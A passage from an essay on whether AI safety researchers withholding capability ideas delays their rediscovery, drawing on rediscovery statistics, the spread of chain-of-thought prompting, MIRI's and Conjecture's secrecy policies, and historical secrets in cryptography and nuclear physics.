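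Both studies are older than the AI systems that now search code for flaws, and no comparable yearly rate for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. A 2025 experiment gives some idea of the change. Security researcher Sean Heelan ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on the code around a Linux kernel flaw he had already found by hand, and the model found it in eight runs. When he gave the model a larger body of code, about 12,000 lines, it found the flaw in one run out of 100.

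At 1% per run, someone who makes 100 independent runs has about a 63% chance of finding the flaw, though they will have to sort through many false alarms. Heelan knew which part of the kernel to search, so his result is not a yearly rate. But many people can run the same model on the same program and will tend to find the same flaws, so rediscovery is probably faster now than in 2017.

### Machine learning

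One systematic count of independent discoveries in machine learning uses a method that misses many of the cases that matter. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading conference, between 2017 and 2025. The search found almost 484,000 pairs of papers from the same year that later papers had used in a similar way, but many of these pairs were on unrelated topics. After Huang removed pairs with shared authors and papers with fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers or no clear topic, 162 pairs remained. The two papers were on the same topic in only four of them.

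Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is much rarer in AI than in physics. Huang suggests that one reason is that AI researchers post drafts online early, so a second team reads the first team's paper and cites it. But Huang's final check for independence excludes any pair in which one paper cites the other, even though teams that discover the same thing often cite each other, as the two J/ψ teams did. The search also misses a pair if one team submitted its paper to another conference. Huang confirmed only one same-topic pair, a paper on how robots fit objects into spaces and a benchmark for safe handling by robot hands, and these hardly look like the same discovery.

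*More of the same?* (2026) counts more broadly, across eight fields including machine learning. Its samples contained 139 pairs of papers with the same idea in 2025, more than five times the yearly average for 2015 to 2020. Most of the later papers did not cite the earlier ones. The increase could mean that researchers are rediscovering ideas more often, but it could also mean that they are copying more or using the same AI tools to write.

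Well-documented cases show that machine-learning teams can develop the same idea independently at nearly the same time. On 20 December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted their paper on the variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to describe data with a few random variables and to generate new examples from them. Such networks had been hard to train because they contain a random step, which blocks the calculation of how to adjust the settings before it. Kingma and Welling wrote the random value as z = μ + σ × ε, where the network sets μ and σ and the noise ε comes from outside, so the calculation can pass through. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra independently developed essentially the same method and posted it 27 days later.

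That trick doesn't work for a random choice between categories, such as which word comes next. Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh posted a way around the problem on 2 November 2016, and Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole posted the same one a day later. Both teams were submitting to ICLR, whose deadline fell that week, so the dates probably make the discoveries look closer together than they were. Jang and colleagues cited the other paper, so the pair fails Huang's check.

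The original trick had been public for almost three years by then. If both teams had kept their extension private, no one could have inferred from the one-day gap between them whether a third team was a month or another three years away.

### What the rates imply for the wait

If a fraction r of ideas find a second discoverer each year, and the chance stays constant, the mean wait is −1/ln(1 − r) years. The figures above then give these waits:

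| Evidence | Chance of rediscovery | Implied mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| US patents, Clancy's upper estimate | 8% in ten years | about 120 years |
| Scientific papers | 2% to 3% a year | 33 to 50 years |
| Privately held software flaws (RAND) | 5.7% a year | 17 years |
| Important scientific ideas, Clancy's illustration | 10% a year | 9.5 years |
| Flaws in popular software (Herr and colleagues) | 15% to 20% a year | 4.5 to 6 years |

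All these waits are much longer than the few months that sceptics of withholding expect. A mean wait of six months would require a rediscovery rate of about 86% a year.

The wait for a second finder tends to be shorter in AI research than in most of these fields, partly because many machine-learning projects take months, not years. If the 2.5% risk applies to a three-month project, it comes to about 10% a year, and the mean wait falls from 40 years to about ten. Crowding can shorten the wait even more. If an AI idea has 50 times as many teams working near it as a typical idea, as the most popular group of proteins does, a 40-year wait falls to a little under ten months. With both adjustments, it falls to about ten weeks. This scaling is rough, because twice as many teams may not double the chance of a discovery. Still, the sceptics could be right about popular problems even though most scientific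 ideas go decades without a second finder.

The published rates also leave out people who find an idea and keep it to themselves, as AI companies do with some of their methods.

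## What has the AI safety community withheld, and what happened next?

The best-documented case in the debate about secrecy is chain-of-thought prompting. In July 2020, users of GPT-3 discovered that the model solved problems better if it first wrote out the steps, and they discussed this openly. Most researchers took up the technique only after Google published a paper on it in January 2022. Conjecture believes the technique's slow spread held AI back considerably, while Christiano believes the delay made almost no difference.

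Outsiders know much less about the ideas that MIRI and Conjecture kept private under formal policies, because neither organisation seems to have published a list of them.

### How game players found it

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model continues the story from whatever the player types. In the summer of 2020, some players had access to a version called Dragon, which ran on GPT-3. *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, recounts that GPT-3 got most multiplication problems wrong when asked for the answer directly. Players found that it could solve them if they wrote a scene in which they led a fictional character through the calculation one step at a time.

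Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, a list of writing on the subject, includes several of these early examples. Some come from anonymous threads on the message board 4chan, where one player got the model to reason by talking to Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese fantasy series. On 17 July 2020 a Twitter user called kleptid reported teaching GPT-3 to check possible answers one by one. Another user, blixt, found it helpful to have the model add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses.

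The technique works because GPT-3 writes one small piece of text at a time and has no working memory apart from the text already on the page. If it has to answer at once, it must do the whole calculation in one go, and its answer is usually a guess. Writing out the steps lets it record intermediate results and use them later. Gwern suspects that GPT-3 didn't do this unprompted because people rarely show their working in the kind of text it was trained on.

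How much the technique helps depends on how good the model already is. Gwern simplifies by assuming that one wrong step spoils the answer, so a model that gets each step right with probability p solves an n-step problem with probability pⁿ. On a five-step problem, a model that gets 70% of steps right reaches the correct answer 17% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 59% of the time, and at 99%, 95% of the time. The same technique can therefore seem unimportant on one model and like a breakthrough on a somewhat better one. According to Gwern, it seems to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and its predecessor GPT-2 had 1.5 billion.

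### From the game to the laboratories

The general idea of chain of thought was older than GPT-3. In 2016 Christiano described a scheme in which models would solve hard problems by using chains of thought and breaking tasks into parts. In 2017 Wang Ling and colleagues trained a program to write out a rationale for its answers to algebra problems. Christiano also reports in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that people at OpenAI discussed chain of thought before they had trained GPT-3.

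This seems to conflict with Gwern's account, in which nobody predicted the technique and users discovered it by experiment. But both can be right, because people at OpenAI could have discussed having a model reason in steps without knowing that GPT-3 would do it when asked, with no special training. The players showed publicly that it would.

In 2021 the idea began to appear in research papers. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell wrote about ways to prompt GPT-3, including getting it to spread its reasoning over more text. Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI published a collection of school maths problems with worked solutions. At the end of November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues reported training models to write intermediate calculations on a "scratchpad" before answering.

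In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google published the paper that named chain-of-thought prompting. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and the model copied the pattern when it answered a new question. This required no further training. In May Takeshi Kojima and colleagues showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" was often enough, even without examples.

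Researchers also began to train models on this kind of reasoning. In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out reasoning for many problems, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it. OpenAI took the big commercial step in September 2024, when it released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained largely by rewarding correct answers.

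These are the main gaps between the dates:

| From | To | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's release to outsiders, June 2020 | First public examples, July 2020 | Under two months |
| First public examples | Google's paper, January 2022 | 18 months |
| Google's paper | Zelikman and colleagues train a model on its own reasoning, March 2022 | Two months |
| Google's paper | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | 32 months |

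### Did the slow spread hold AI back?

In 2023, Conjecture argued against speeding up AI capabilities, using chain-of-thought prompting as its main example. It wrote that the technique took "a few years" to become known beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that this delay "drastically slowed down progress". Once the technique was public, companies trained models to use it, and Conjecture named Google's PaLM as an example. It said that written reasoning also made models more useful to the companies' own researchers, and it expected these gains to compound by attracting investment.

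Christiano disagreed with nearly all of this. He doubted that the idea had come from AI Dungeon, and thought that anyone who wanted a model to do maths would try it. In his view, it caught on around the time of PaLM, in 2022, because PaLM was large and capable enough to use it well. He thought the delay had almost no effect on when powerful AI would arrive, and that any effect came from investment growing later.

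Conjecture's "few years" is an exaggeration. Google's paper appeared 18 months after the first public examples, and Reynolds and McDonell's came out in early 2021. The circle of people who knew wasn't so small either. Gwern says GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely, and Gwern's own page on GPT-3 drew attention to it.

Christiano says that the idea appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. The dates are consistent with this, but independence is harder to establish because people who were excited about GPT-3 in July 2020 read the same forums, and one early user could have picked up the trick from another. Gwern puts "rediscovered" in quotation marks when describing how EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built open language models, and several academic teams later came to the same technique. Still, even if only two of the July finds were independent,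 outsiders needed just a few weeks to find the idea once they could use the model.

Christiano says the technique then spread slowly because OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well. OpenAI did keep a waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, and several of the papers that made the technique known came from researchers at companies with their own large models. A university group that read about the technique in 2020 often had no model to try it on.

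The second reason is only partly convincing. GPT-3 must have been large enough for the technique to work, since the players found it. But by the pⁿ calculation, a method could work well enough to amuse players and still be too unreliable to interest a company. Such a method would become valuable as models improved, even if nobody learned anything new about it.

Gwern's directory also suggests that interest grew gradually. It lists nine items from 2020 (mostly posts and tweets), 19 from 2021 and 38 from 2022. These numbers are a rough guide, since one person chose the items and many are only loosely related to the technique. But the yearly count had already roughly doubled by the time Google's paper came out, and it doubled again the next year. A sharper jump would be likely if the whole field had been waiting for someone to reveal the secret.

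Conjecture has the stronger case on how much the idea mattered. In early 2023, Christiano asked what significant gain had come from training models to use chain of thought, and noted that ChatGPT didn't rely on it. The release of o1 later showed such a gain, and training models to reason in writing is now standard for the most capable systems. Woodruff and colleagues (2026), listed in the directory, estimate that without written reasoning, today's best models have about an even chance of solving problems that take a person only three minutes.

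An important idea can arrive late without delaying the systems that use it. Zelikman and colleagues had trained a model on its own reasoning two months after Google's paper, but OpenAI didn't release o1 until 30 months later. Most of that time must have gone to something other than the basic idea, most likely developing better underlying models, getting enough computing power to train them on very long chains of reasoning, and doing a lot of engineering. If companies had to wait for those anyway, learning about chain of thought in August 2020 would have brought o1 forward by little or nothing.

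The earlier delay could have mattered more if researchers had to work through a series of steps, from prompting to small training experiments to large ones. Starting 18 months earlier might then have made every step happen sooner. OpenAI hasn't published a full history of how it developed o1, so outsiders can't tell which steps depended on earlier ones and which had to wait for hardware.

We can still work out what Conjecture's word "drastically" would require. If knowing about chain of thought speeds up all AI research by 1%, losing that gain for 18 months delays progress by about five days. A 5% speedup makes the delay 27 days, and a six-month delay would require a speedup of one-third. That isn't plausible for a prompting trick that helped mainly with multi-step problems and, by Christiano's account, didn't yet work very well. A delay of between zero and a few weeks fits the dates much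 better.

The argument about investment doesn't change this by much. Both sides agree that investment is the most likely route to a larger effect. But investors' rush into AI followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, ten months after Google's paper, and it was the chatbot's fluency that impressed the public. A more capable GPT-3 might have started the rush earlier, but nobody has shown that better arithmetic in 2020 would have been enough.

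### Did anyone withhold it?

The people who found chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020 publicly posted screenshots of it. Conjecture said the idea had been kept from spreading for a significant time, citing several sources, including a Reddit comment by Gwern. But Gwern describes an open discussion that academics were slow to notice. They had little reason to look for research results in 4chan threads about a fantasy game, whose players had no reason to write papers.

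This makes the case a poor test of secrecy, but a good illustration of Leake's point that publicity comes in degrees. For 18 months, only a few people knew the idea, although it was available to everyone. One more player staying silent would have gained nothing, but a well-known researcher who tested the trick properly in August 2020 and wrote a paper about it could have made it widely known more than a year sooner. For a safety researcher who wanted to slow the field, the important choice was whether to promote an idea that was already public.

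OpenAI came closest to withholding the technique. If Christiano's account is right, OpenAI staff had discussed it while outsiders had no model to try it on. He gives no date for those discussions and doesn't say whether anyone decided against publishing. The staff may have thought the idea too obvious to write up, or had no results to report before GPT-3 existed.

Outsiders found the idea less than two months after they could use GPT-3, and OpenAI's silence about it no longer mattered. Until then, OpenAI's control of GPT-3 had kept the idea private. When a company keeps a new model to itself, it also keeps private whatever thousands of users would discover about it in their first weeks. An individual safety researcher has no comparable way to hide an idea about a model that everyone can use.

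The evidence that Conjecture withheld the technique is much weaker. It comes from the forum commenter quoted earlier, who gave no source. The commenter told Herd that Conjecture had withheld it "for a month or two" while several other people found the idea, some of whom published papers about it.

The timing is also puzzling. Conjecture announced its existence in April 2022, more than two months after Google's paper came out. To have withheld the idea before publication, its staff must already have been working together quietly, unless the story is about something its founders did earlier.

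Conjecture's own account doesn't support the claim. When Christiano asked why it thought the idea came from AI Dungeon, it replied that it had heard the story from various sources. It didn't say that it had kept the technique secret itself, though that would have been an obvious thing to mention in an argument about the benefits of secrecy. There seems to be no published first-hand statement that it did.

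The story may have started at EleutherAI, but that is a guess that nothing public confirms. Connor Leahy, who founded Conjecture, had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, and Gwern names the group among those who found the idea later. If somebody in that circle kept quiet for a month or two in 2021, they gained nothing, because the idea had been on public forums since the previous summer.

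A safety researcher who was the only one to have discovered chain of thought would also have had a reason to publish it, because keeping it private to slow AI down would have meant withholding one of the more promising tools for making AI safe. Written reasoning lets people read some of what a model is doing on the way to an answer. Christiano considers systems built from such readable steps an unusually safe way to reach a given level of capability, and had been recommending something like them for years.

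### MIRI's closed research

MIRI adopted the field's best-known secrecy policy. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that MIRI, which had previously published much of its work, would keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. The policy covered a set of research directions that MIRI had started in 2017 and described to outsiders only in general terms.

Soares gave several reasons. MIRI was trying to understand more clearly how intelligent systems work, and he thought that understanding might also help others build them. MIRI could still publish a withheld result later, whereas publication could not be undone. He also wanted researchers to follow their ideas without avoiding those they might not be able to share.

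Two years later MIRI reported that this research had made limited progress. Its leaders were less hopeful about it and had begun to look for other approaches. By 2024 MIRI had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and had made public communication and policy its main work.

MIRI judged the research a failure as alignment work, which doesn't quite show that keeping it secret achieved nothing. A project can fail to show how to align an AI system and still produce a useful idea about how to build one. MIRI hasn't described the results in enough detail for outsiders to tell whether this happened, or for machine-learning researchers to check whether they have since found the same things.

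Still, the delay is probably small. MIRI's work was mathematical and far removed from the large neural networks that have driven progress since 2018. A company would probably have needed years to develop an idea for an entirely different way of building AI, and most such ideas never work. Withholding an insight good enough to change the direction of the field could have caused a longer delay. MIRI was looking for insights that deep, so this is conceivable, but there is no evidence that it found one.

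MIRI did publish one idea that it thought might help capabilities. At the end of November 2021, it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to train a model to write down its thoughts along with a story, so that researchers could try to understand and shape those thoughts. For training data, MIRI wanted a collection of AI Dungeon-style stories annotated with the thoughts behind each passage. It offered $200,000 in prizes for the first part of the collection and set aside another $1 million for anyone who could produce it on a larger scale.

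Soares wrote in the announcement that he found it plausible that training on such stories would produce capabilities advances. MIRI went ahead anyway because it wanted the data for alignment research. The same week, Nye and colleagues published their work on scratchpads, in which they trained models to write out intermediate steps in calculations and computer programs. The projects differed, but both involved training models on visible reasoning, and MIRI could hardly have kept that general idea out of circulation by staying silent.

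Three years later, a commenter on the announcement noted that models with visible thoughts had arrived, including o1-preview and early reasoning models from DeepSeek, and called Soares's prediction a good one. They doubted that the companies had built these models by training on stories annotated with thoughts. DeepSeek's account of R1 is consistent with that doubt, since the model's training relied heavily on rewards for correct answers.

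MIRI published a good guess about where capabilities would come from and committed more than a million dollars to it, but apparently had little influence on how companies developed those capabilities. This supports the critics who told Leake that researchers ignore most untested ideas. But it is only one case, and the annotated stories were expensive to write. A cheaper idea supported by an experiment might have spread faster.

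### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture took a more formal approach, publishing its *Internal Infohazard Policy* in 2022. The community uses "infohazard" to mean information that could do harm if it spread, but the policy covered only information that might advance AGI capabilities. By making the policy public, Conjecture hoped to hold itself to account, writing "shame on us if we break this principle", and to make it easier for organisations to work together on sensitive projects.

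Conjecture's policy has three levels of secrecy for projects. Only named individuals know about a secret project, a wider but still limited group knows about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. Each secret or private project must have a written list of who knows about it. The company recognised that this list is a small security risk but considered it necessary for coordination.

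One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to everything. Leahy originally held the role, with three named colleagues next in line. If Conjecture works on a secret project with another organisation, each side's coordinator can see it. Staff who are asked directly should admit that a policy prevents them from discussing some things, and explain why. An outsider could therefore learn that Conjecture was hiding something without learning what.

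Anyone at Conjecture can propose making a project less secret. A project can go from secret to private only if every member of the project and the coordinator agree. Information can be made public only if every member agrees and a strong majority of trusted people outside the company approve.

These rules favour keeping results private. Suppose a project has five members, and each would independently agree to publish a given result 80% of the time. All five would agree only about a third of the time, even before consulting the outside advisers. Conjecture preferred to err in this direction because, as it had explained earlier, information can't be recalled once it has spread, and keeping work private at first gives people time to decide whether to share it.

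Strict publication rules don't stop people from leaving or others from having the same idea. A later version, Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy*, replaces the named successors with job titles, starting with the chief executive. According to Wikipedia, Leahy held that post until 2026 and now works for ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. As coordinator, he had access to every secret the company held under the policy, and he took that knowledge with him when he left.

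Some readers were uneasy when the policy came out, including one commenter whose first impression was that it was "worrying". Another point in the comments was that the coordinator has to respond quickly to requests, since researchers can't share a secret more widely without the coordinator's consent.

Nobody outside Conjecture can say how much delay the policy caused, because the company doesn't seem to have published a list of ideas that it held back and others later found. The access documents could help if they still exist, since they would show which ideas the company had and who knew about them. Unless Conjecture releases some of them, outsiders can infer from the policy that the company took secrecy seriously, but almost nothing about the resulting delay.

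### Ideas that are still private

Many safety researchers say or imply that they are withholding something, but they rarely give a date or enough detail for anyone to check. The people with the best ideas may be the quietest, as Herd fears, but an outsider couldn't distinguish them from researchers who are quiet because they have no good ideas.

An outsider also cannot tell whether a private idea doesn't work, is already being used secretly at a company, or works and is still unknown to everyone else.

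Even the researcher who has an idea often can't tell whether it is dangerous. A critic of the community's secrecy has proposed calling an idea dangerous only when there is strong evidence for it. The idea should improve capabilities more than the typical paper at a leading conference, already work on real systems at scale, not yet be known to the machine-learning community, and have no special value for safety.

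Few private ideas could pass all of these tests. Showing that an idea works at scale takes a lot of computing power and is itself capabilities research. Chain-of-thought prompting in July 2020 was unusual because players could test it on one of the world's largest models for the price of a game. It would have failed the last test because of its value for safety. Another member of the community objected to using such strict criteria as a general rule, and a researcher who waits for proof at scale may indeed have told many people by then.

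The cases that do become public also give a misleading picture. Suppose safety researchers have withheld 100 ideas. Of these, 70 don't work, 20 work and were found and published by others within two years, and 10 work but haven't been found by anyone else. The researchers who withheld the 20 can safely say so, because those ideas are already public. Those who withheld the 10 can't describe them without revealing them, and those who withheld the 70 have little reason to mention them. An outsider who collected the public claims would wrongly conclude that withheld ideas always work and that others always find them within two years.

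Both impressions would be wrong, and they skew the estimated delay in opposite directions. Leaving out the 70 failures makes the average private idea look more valuable than it is. Leaving out the ten that are still hidden makes the waits look too short, and the earlier calculations suggest that a few very long waits can account for most of the expected delay. So the quick rediscovery of chain of thought doesn't show that every good idea will be found as quickly.

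Claims made afterwards are also hard to trust, because a researcher who reads a new paper and remembers having had the same idea may have had only a vague version of it. Christiano's 2016 proposal mentioned chains of thought, but a reader couldn't have learned from it which prompt would work on GPT-3, which didn't yet exist. If he had kept the proposal private, he could later have claimed in good faith to have withheld chain-of-thought prompting for four years. A sealed description dated before the paper would be more convincing, but no safety researcher seems to have released one that matches a later breakthrough.

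## How long did documented scientific secrets last?

Intelligence agencies and wartime physicists left dated records of their secret results, but AI safety researchers lack such records. In two cases from cryptography and one from nuclear physics, we can compare when a result was found in secret with when outsiders found it. The gap ranged from zero to about 16 years.

### Public-key cryptography

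In public-key cryptography, the recipient publishes one key that anyone can use to encode messages and keeps a second, private key to decode them. Two strangers can therefore communicate securely without first agreeing on a shared secret.

James Ellis, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proved in January 1970 that two people could, in principle, communicate securely without already sharing a secret. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, had thought this obviously impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for a way to do it. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 report from Bell Telephone. Its unnamed author suggested that a person receiving a call could add noise to the line to hide the speaker's voice, and then subtract the noise, since he knew what he had added. The scheme was impractical, but it showed Ellis that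 secure communication was possible without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encoding.

Ellis was weak in number theory, and for almost four years nobody at GCHQ found a practical method. Then a new recruit, Clifford Cocks, heard about the problem from his mentor and worked out the basis of a solution overnight. In the method he described in a paper dated 20 November 1973, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product, N. The sender treats the message as a number M and sends the remainder when M^N is divided by N. Decoding the message requires the two primes, which are very hard to recover from N. In January 1974 Cocks's colleague Malcolm Williamson described another method, in which the sender and recipient both raise numbers to secret powers.

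Two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976. According to Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history written for the US National Security Agency (NSA), Ellis wrote in a classified paper that July that the two had little idea how to make it work. A month later Diffie and Hellman had a practical method that relied on the same mathematical difficulty as Williamson's, and they published it in November. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT described the method now called RSA. It uses M^e where Cocks used M^N, so Cocks's method is the special case in which e equals N.

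Ellis's idea stayed secret for almost six and a half years, Cocks's method for three years and four months, and Williamson's for just under three years. Ellis had thought about the problem for longer than almost anyone, yet he misjudged how close outsiders were to solving it. A safety researcher guessing how long an idea will stay hidden probably knows less about the competition than Ellis did.

Outsiders also moved faster than GCHQ once they had the idea. GCHQ took almost four years to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while outsiders went from the June 1976 conference to RSA in ten months. Luck may explain some of the gap, since Cocks might have joined GCHQ earlier. But publication let any interested mathematician try the problem, and outsiders found things GCHQ had missed, including another family of methods that later proved weak. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* argues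 that GCHQ also missed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message.

Years passed between Clifford Cocks's secret discovery at GCHQ and the public discovery of RSA, but the secrecy seems to have delayed the method's use very little. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he says that GCHQ seriously considered using his method but decided, correctly for the time, that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. Few people outside government wanted cryptography at the time. Hellman's *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* noted in 1978 that businesses had only recently become interested. Most of the demand came with online payments in the 1990s, long after RSA was public.

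The NSA worried about losing its advantage. One of its officials concluded in October 1976 that the technique was no longer secret, and in 1979 an NSA mathematician warned that public knowledge would make foreign messages harder to read. Bomgardner thinks the agency kept doing its job successfully, but outsiders can't check how much intelligence it lost.

GCHQ didn't admit its role until December 1997. By then, its secrecy had long protected only the fact that it had been first, and even that had partly leaked. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, he asked how Ellis had come to invent the technique. Ellis replied, "that is what you did".

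### Differential cryptanalysis

Another cryptographic secret from the 1970s lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994), a member of the design team, revealed that the team had known since 1974 about a powerful way to break ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis.

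The attacker gets a machine that holds the secret key to encode pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES repeatedly combines the message with parts of the key, k, but comparing two messages cancels the key:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, so the attacker can follow the difference between the messages without knowing the key. DES also passes the bits through lookup tables, and some differences come out of these tables more often than others. With enough pairs of messages, the attacker can use that pattern to work out the key.

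IBM chose the tables to make the pattern as faint as it could. For any difference between two inputs to a table, no particular difference between the outputs has more than a one in four chance of occurring. The team also arranged the cipher so that an attacker would have to predict the results of about 19 tables over 12 rounds of encoding. If the tables behave independently, the chance of predicting them all correctly is at most (1/4)^19, or about one in 275 billion. The best published attack was even harder and needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages.

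Outsiders began to find the technique in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of its ideas to break a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started working on the technique the same year. Sean Murphy published it in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon published several papers of their own. The secret lasted 14 years if it ended with den Boer's attack and 16 if it ended with full publication.

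Coppersmith is describing his own team's foresight, but the tables in DES support his account, since they resist the attack far better than random tables would. He says that after discussions with the NSA, the design criteria were kept private because publishing them would reveal the technique and make the United States lose its lead over other countries. He doesn't say whether the NSA had found the technique first.

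The attack on ciphers stayed secret at least four times as long as Cocks's method. State protection can't explain the difference, because both had it. A likelier reason is that people outside government had a practical need for public-key cryptography. Computer networks were growing, and their users had no cheap way to agree on keys. The attack was useful mainly to people who broke or designed ciphers, and few of them worked openly in the 1970s.

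IBM's precautions probably also helped hide the technique. DES was the obvious cipher for outsiders to study, but anyone who compared pairs of messages encrypted with the full version would have seen almost nothing. FEAL was a much easier target. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir say FEAL motivated the first version of their attack.

The earlier delay calculations assumed that the chance of rediscovery is the same every month. In this case, it seems to have been tiny for more than a decade and then risen sharply when a weaker cipher appeared. Chain-of-thought prompting fits the same pattern, since users found it within weeks of GPT-3's release. An idea that has stayed private for years may not stay private after the next new model is released.

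This secret probably had larger effects than GCHQ's. Companies that designed ciphers in the 1980s didn't know about one of the main attacks their ciphers had to resist, and NTT's was vulnerable to it. The NSA may have read messages that better ciphers would have protected, but it hasn't published any record of doing so.

### Nuclear fission

The physicists who tried to keep nuclear research secret in 1939 did so without government backing. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had feared since 1933 that a chain reaction could power a bomb. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with one another. When he heard about the discovery of fission in January 1939, he urged Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep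 quiet, but Fermi dismissed the idea with "Nuts!"

Spencer Weart describes what followed in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also studying fission, that a cable might follow if American physicists agreed on secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had just found the same thing independently and had sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, but Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication.

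At the end of March Szilard's friends cabled Joliot's group in Paris to ask it not to publish further results. By then two leading British physicists backed the plan, a laboratory in Washington had promised to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review* knew about it. Joliot refused in early April, and on 22 April his group published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries started official research.

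The Columbia group's silence had lasted about three weeks. According to Weart, only the groups in New York and Paris were then doing this kind of experiment, so the plan failed even though there was only one rival to persuade. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and also had practical reasons to refuse. His group might lose credit and funding to anyone who broke the pact, and copies sent privately to laboratories in several countries would probably reach Germany anyway. His group had also read a press report that wrongly credited its discovery to the Washington laboratory, so the secret seemed to be out already.

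Secrecy worked better in 1940. In February, Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. In May, he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper arguing that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. That element, plutonium, later fuelled the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. In June, the physicist Gregory Breit asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publication. Within weeks, the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission, without government involvement.

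Breit succeeded partly because Germany was conquering France, and physicists who had opposed secrecy six months earlier now felt almost at war. He also needed only a few editors to agree. He told authors that he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates, so they didn't have to give up credit.

Even so, the censorship did not stop Germans from having the same ideas. In July 1940, less than two months after Turner sent Szilard his paper, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed in a report to the German army that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new explosive element. Germany never had a working reactor to make it in.

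### Did the graphite secret matter?

The best-known result that American physicists withheld was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns (a unit for how likely an atom is to capture a neutron), low enough for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it private.

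In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen made a similar measurement in Germany and got 7.5 millibarns, plus or minus 1. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German programme concentrated on heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart argues that publishing Fermi's number might have changed the course of the war.

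Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime results with modern data, which put carbon's absorption at about 3.2 millibarns. Both countries had used a wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons, so their absorption figures were off by about 20%. Bothe also burned some of his graphite and measured the ash to estimate how much the impurities absorbed. He didn't know that boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, largely escapes during burning. Fermi had done the same test two weeks earlier, and the missing boron puzzled his colleagues too.

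German scientists discovered the problem without Fermi's number. Werner Heisenberg predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns in 1939, and by spring 1941 Wilhelm Hanle had found boron in the type of graphite Bothe used. In a February 1942 review, the German army accepted that Bothe's sample was impure but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

Park and colleagues think this decision was reasonable. The Americans succeeded because they found unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, improved the manufacturing process and had the government take over a large company's graphite production. Germany didn't have enough coke even for steel. By the corrected figures, its best graphite had a neutron absorption cross-section of 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 for the graphite developed for the first American reactor.

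Their case is stronger than Weart's, partly because Germany's imports of American petroleum coke ended in January 1940, three months before Fermi's measurement, so publishing the measurement could not have led Germany to stock up. Publication might still have led German physicists to look for boron a year earlier, when the army was more interested in their work. Weart also points out that British and Soviet scientists neglected carbon at first, and Germany's shortage has no bearing on them.

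Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is weak evidence that secrecy kept Germany ignorant. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* describes the last reactor experiment by Heisenberg's team, which hung 664 uranium cubes in heavy water and failed to sustain a chain reaction. More heavy water might have made the reactor work without any American secret.

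### When silence gives the secret away

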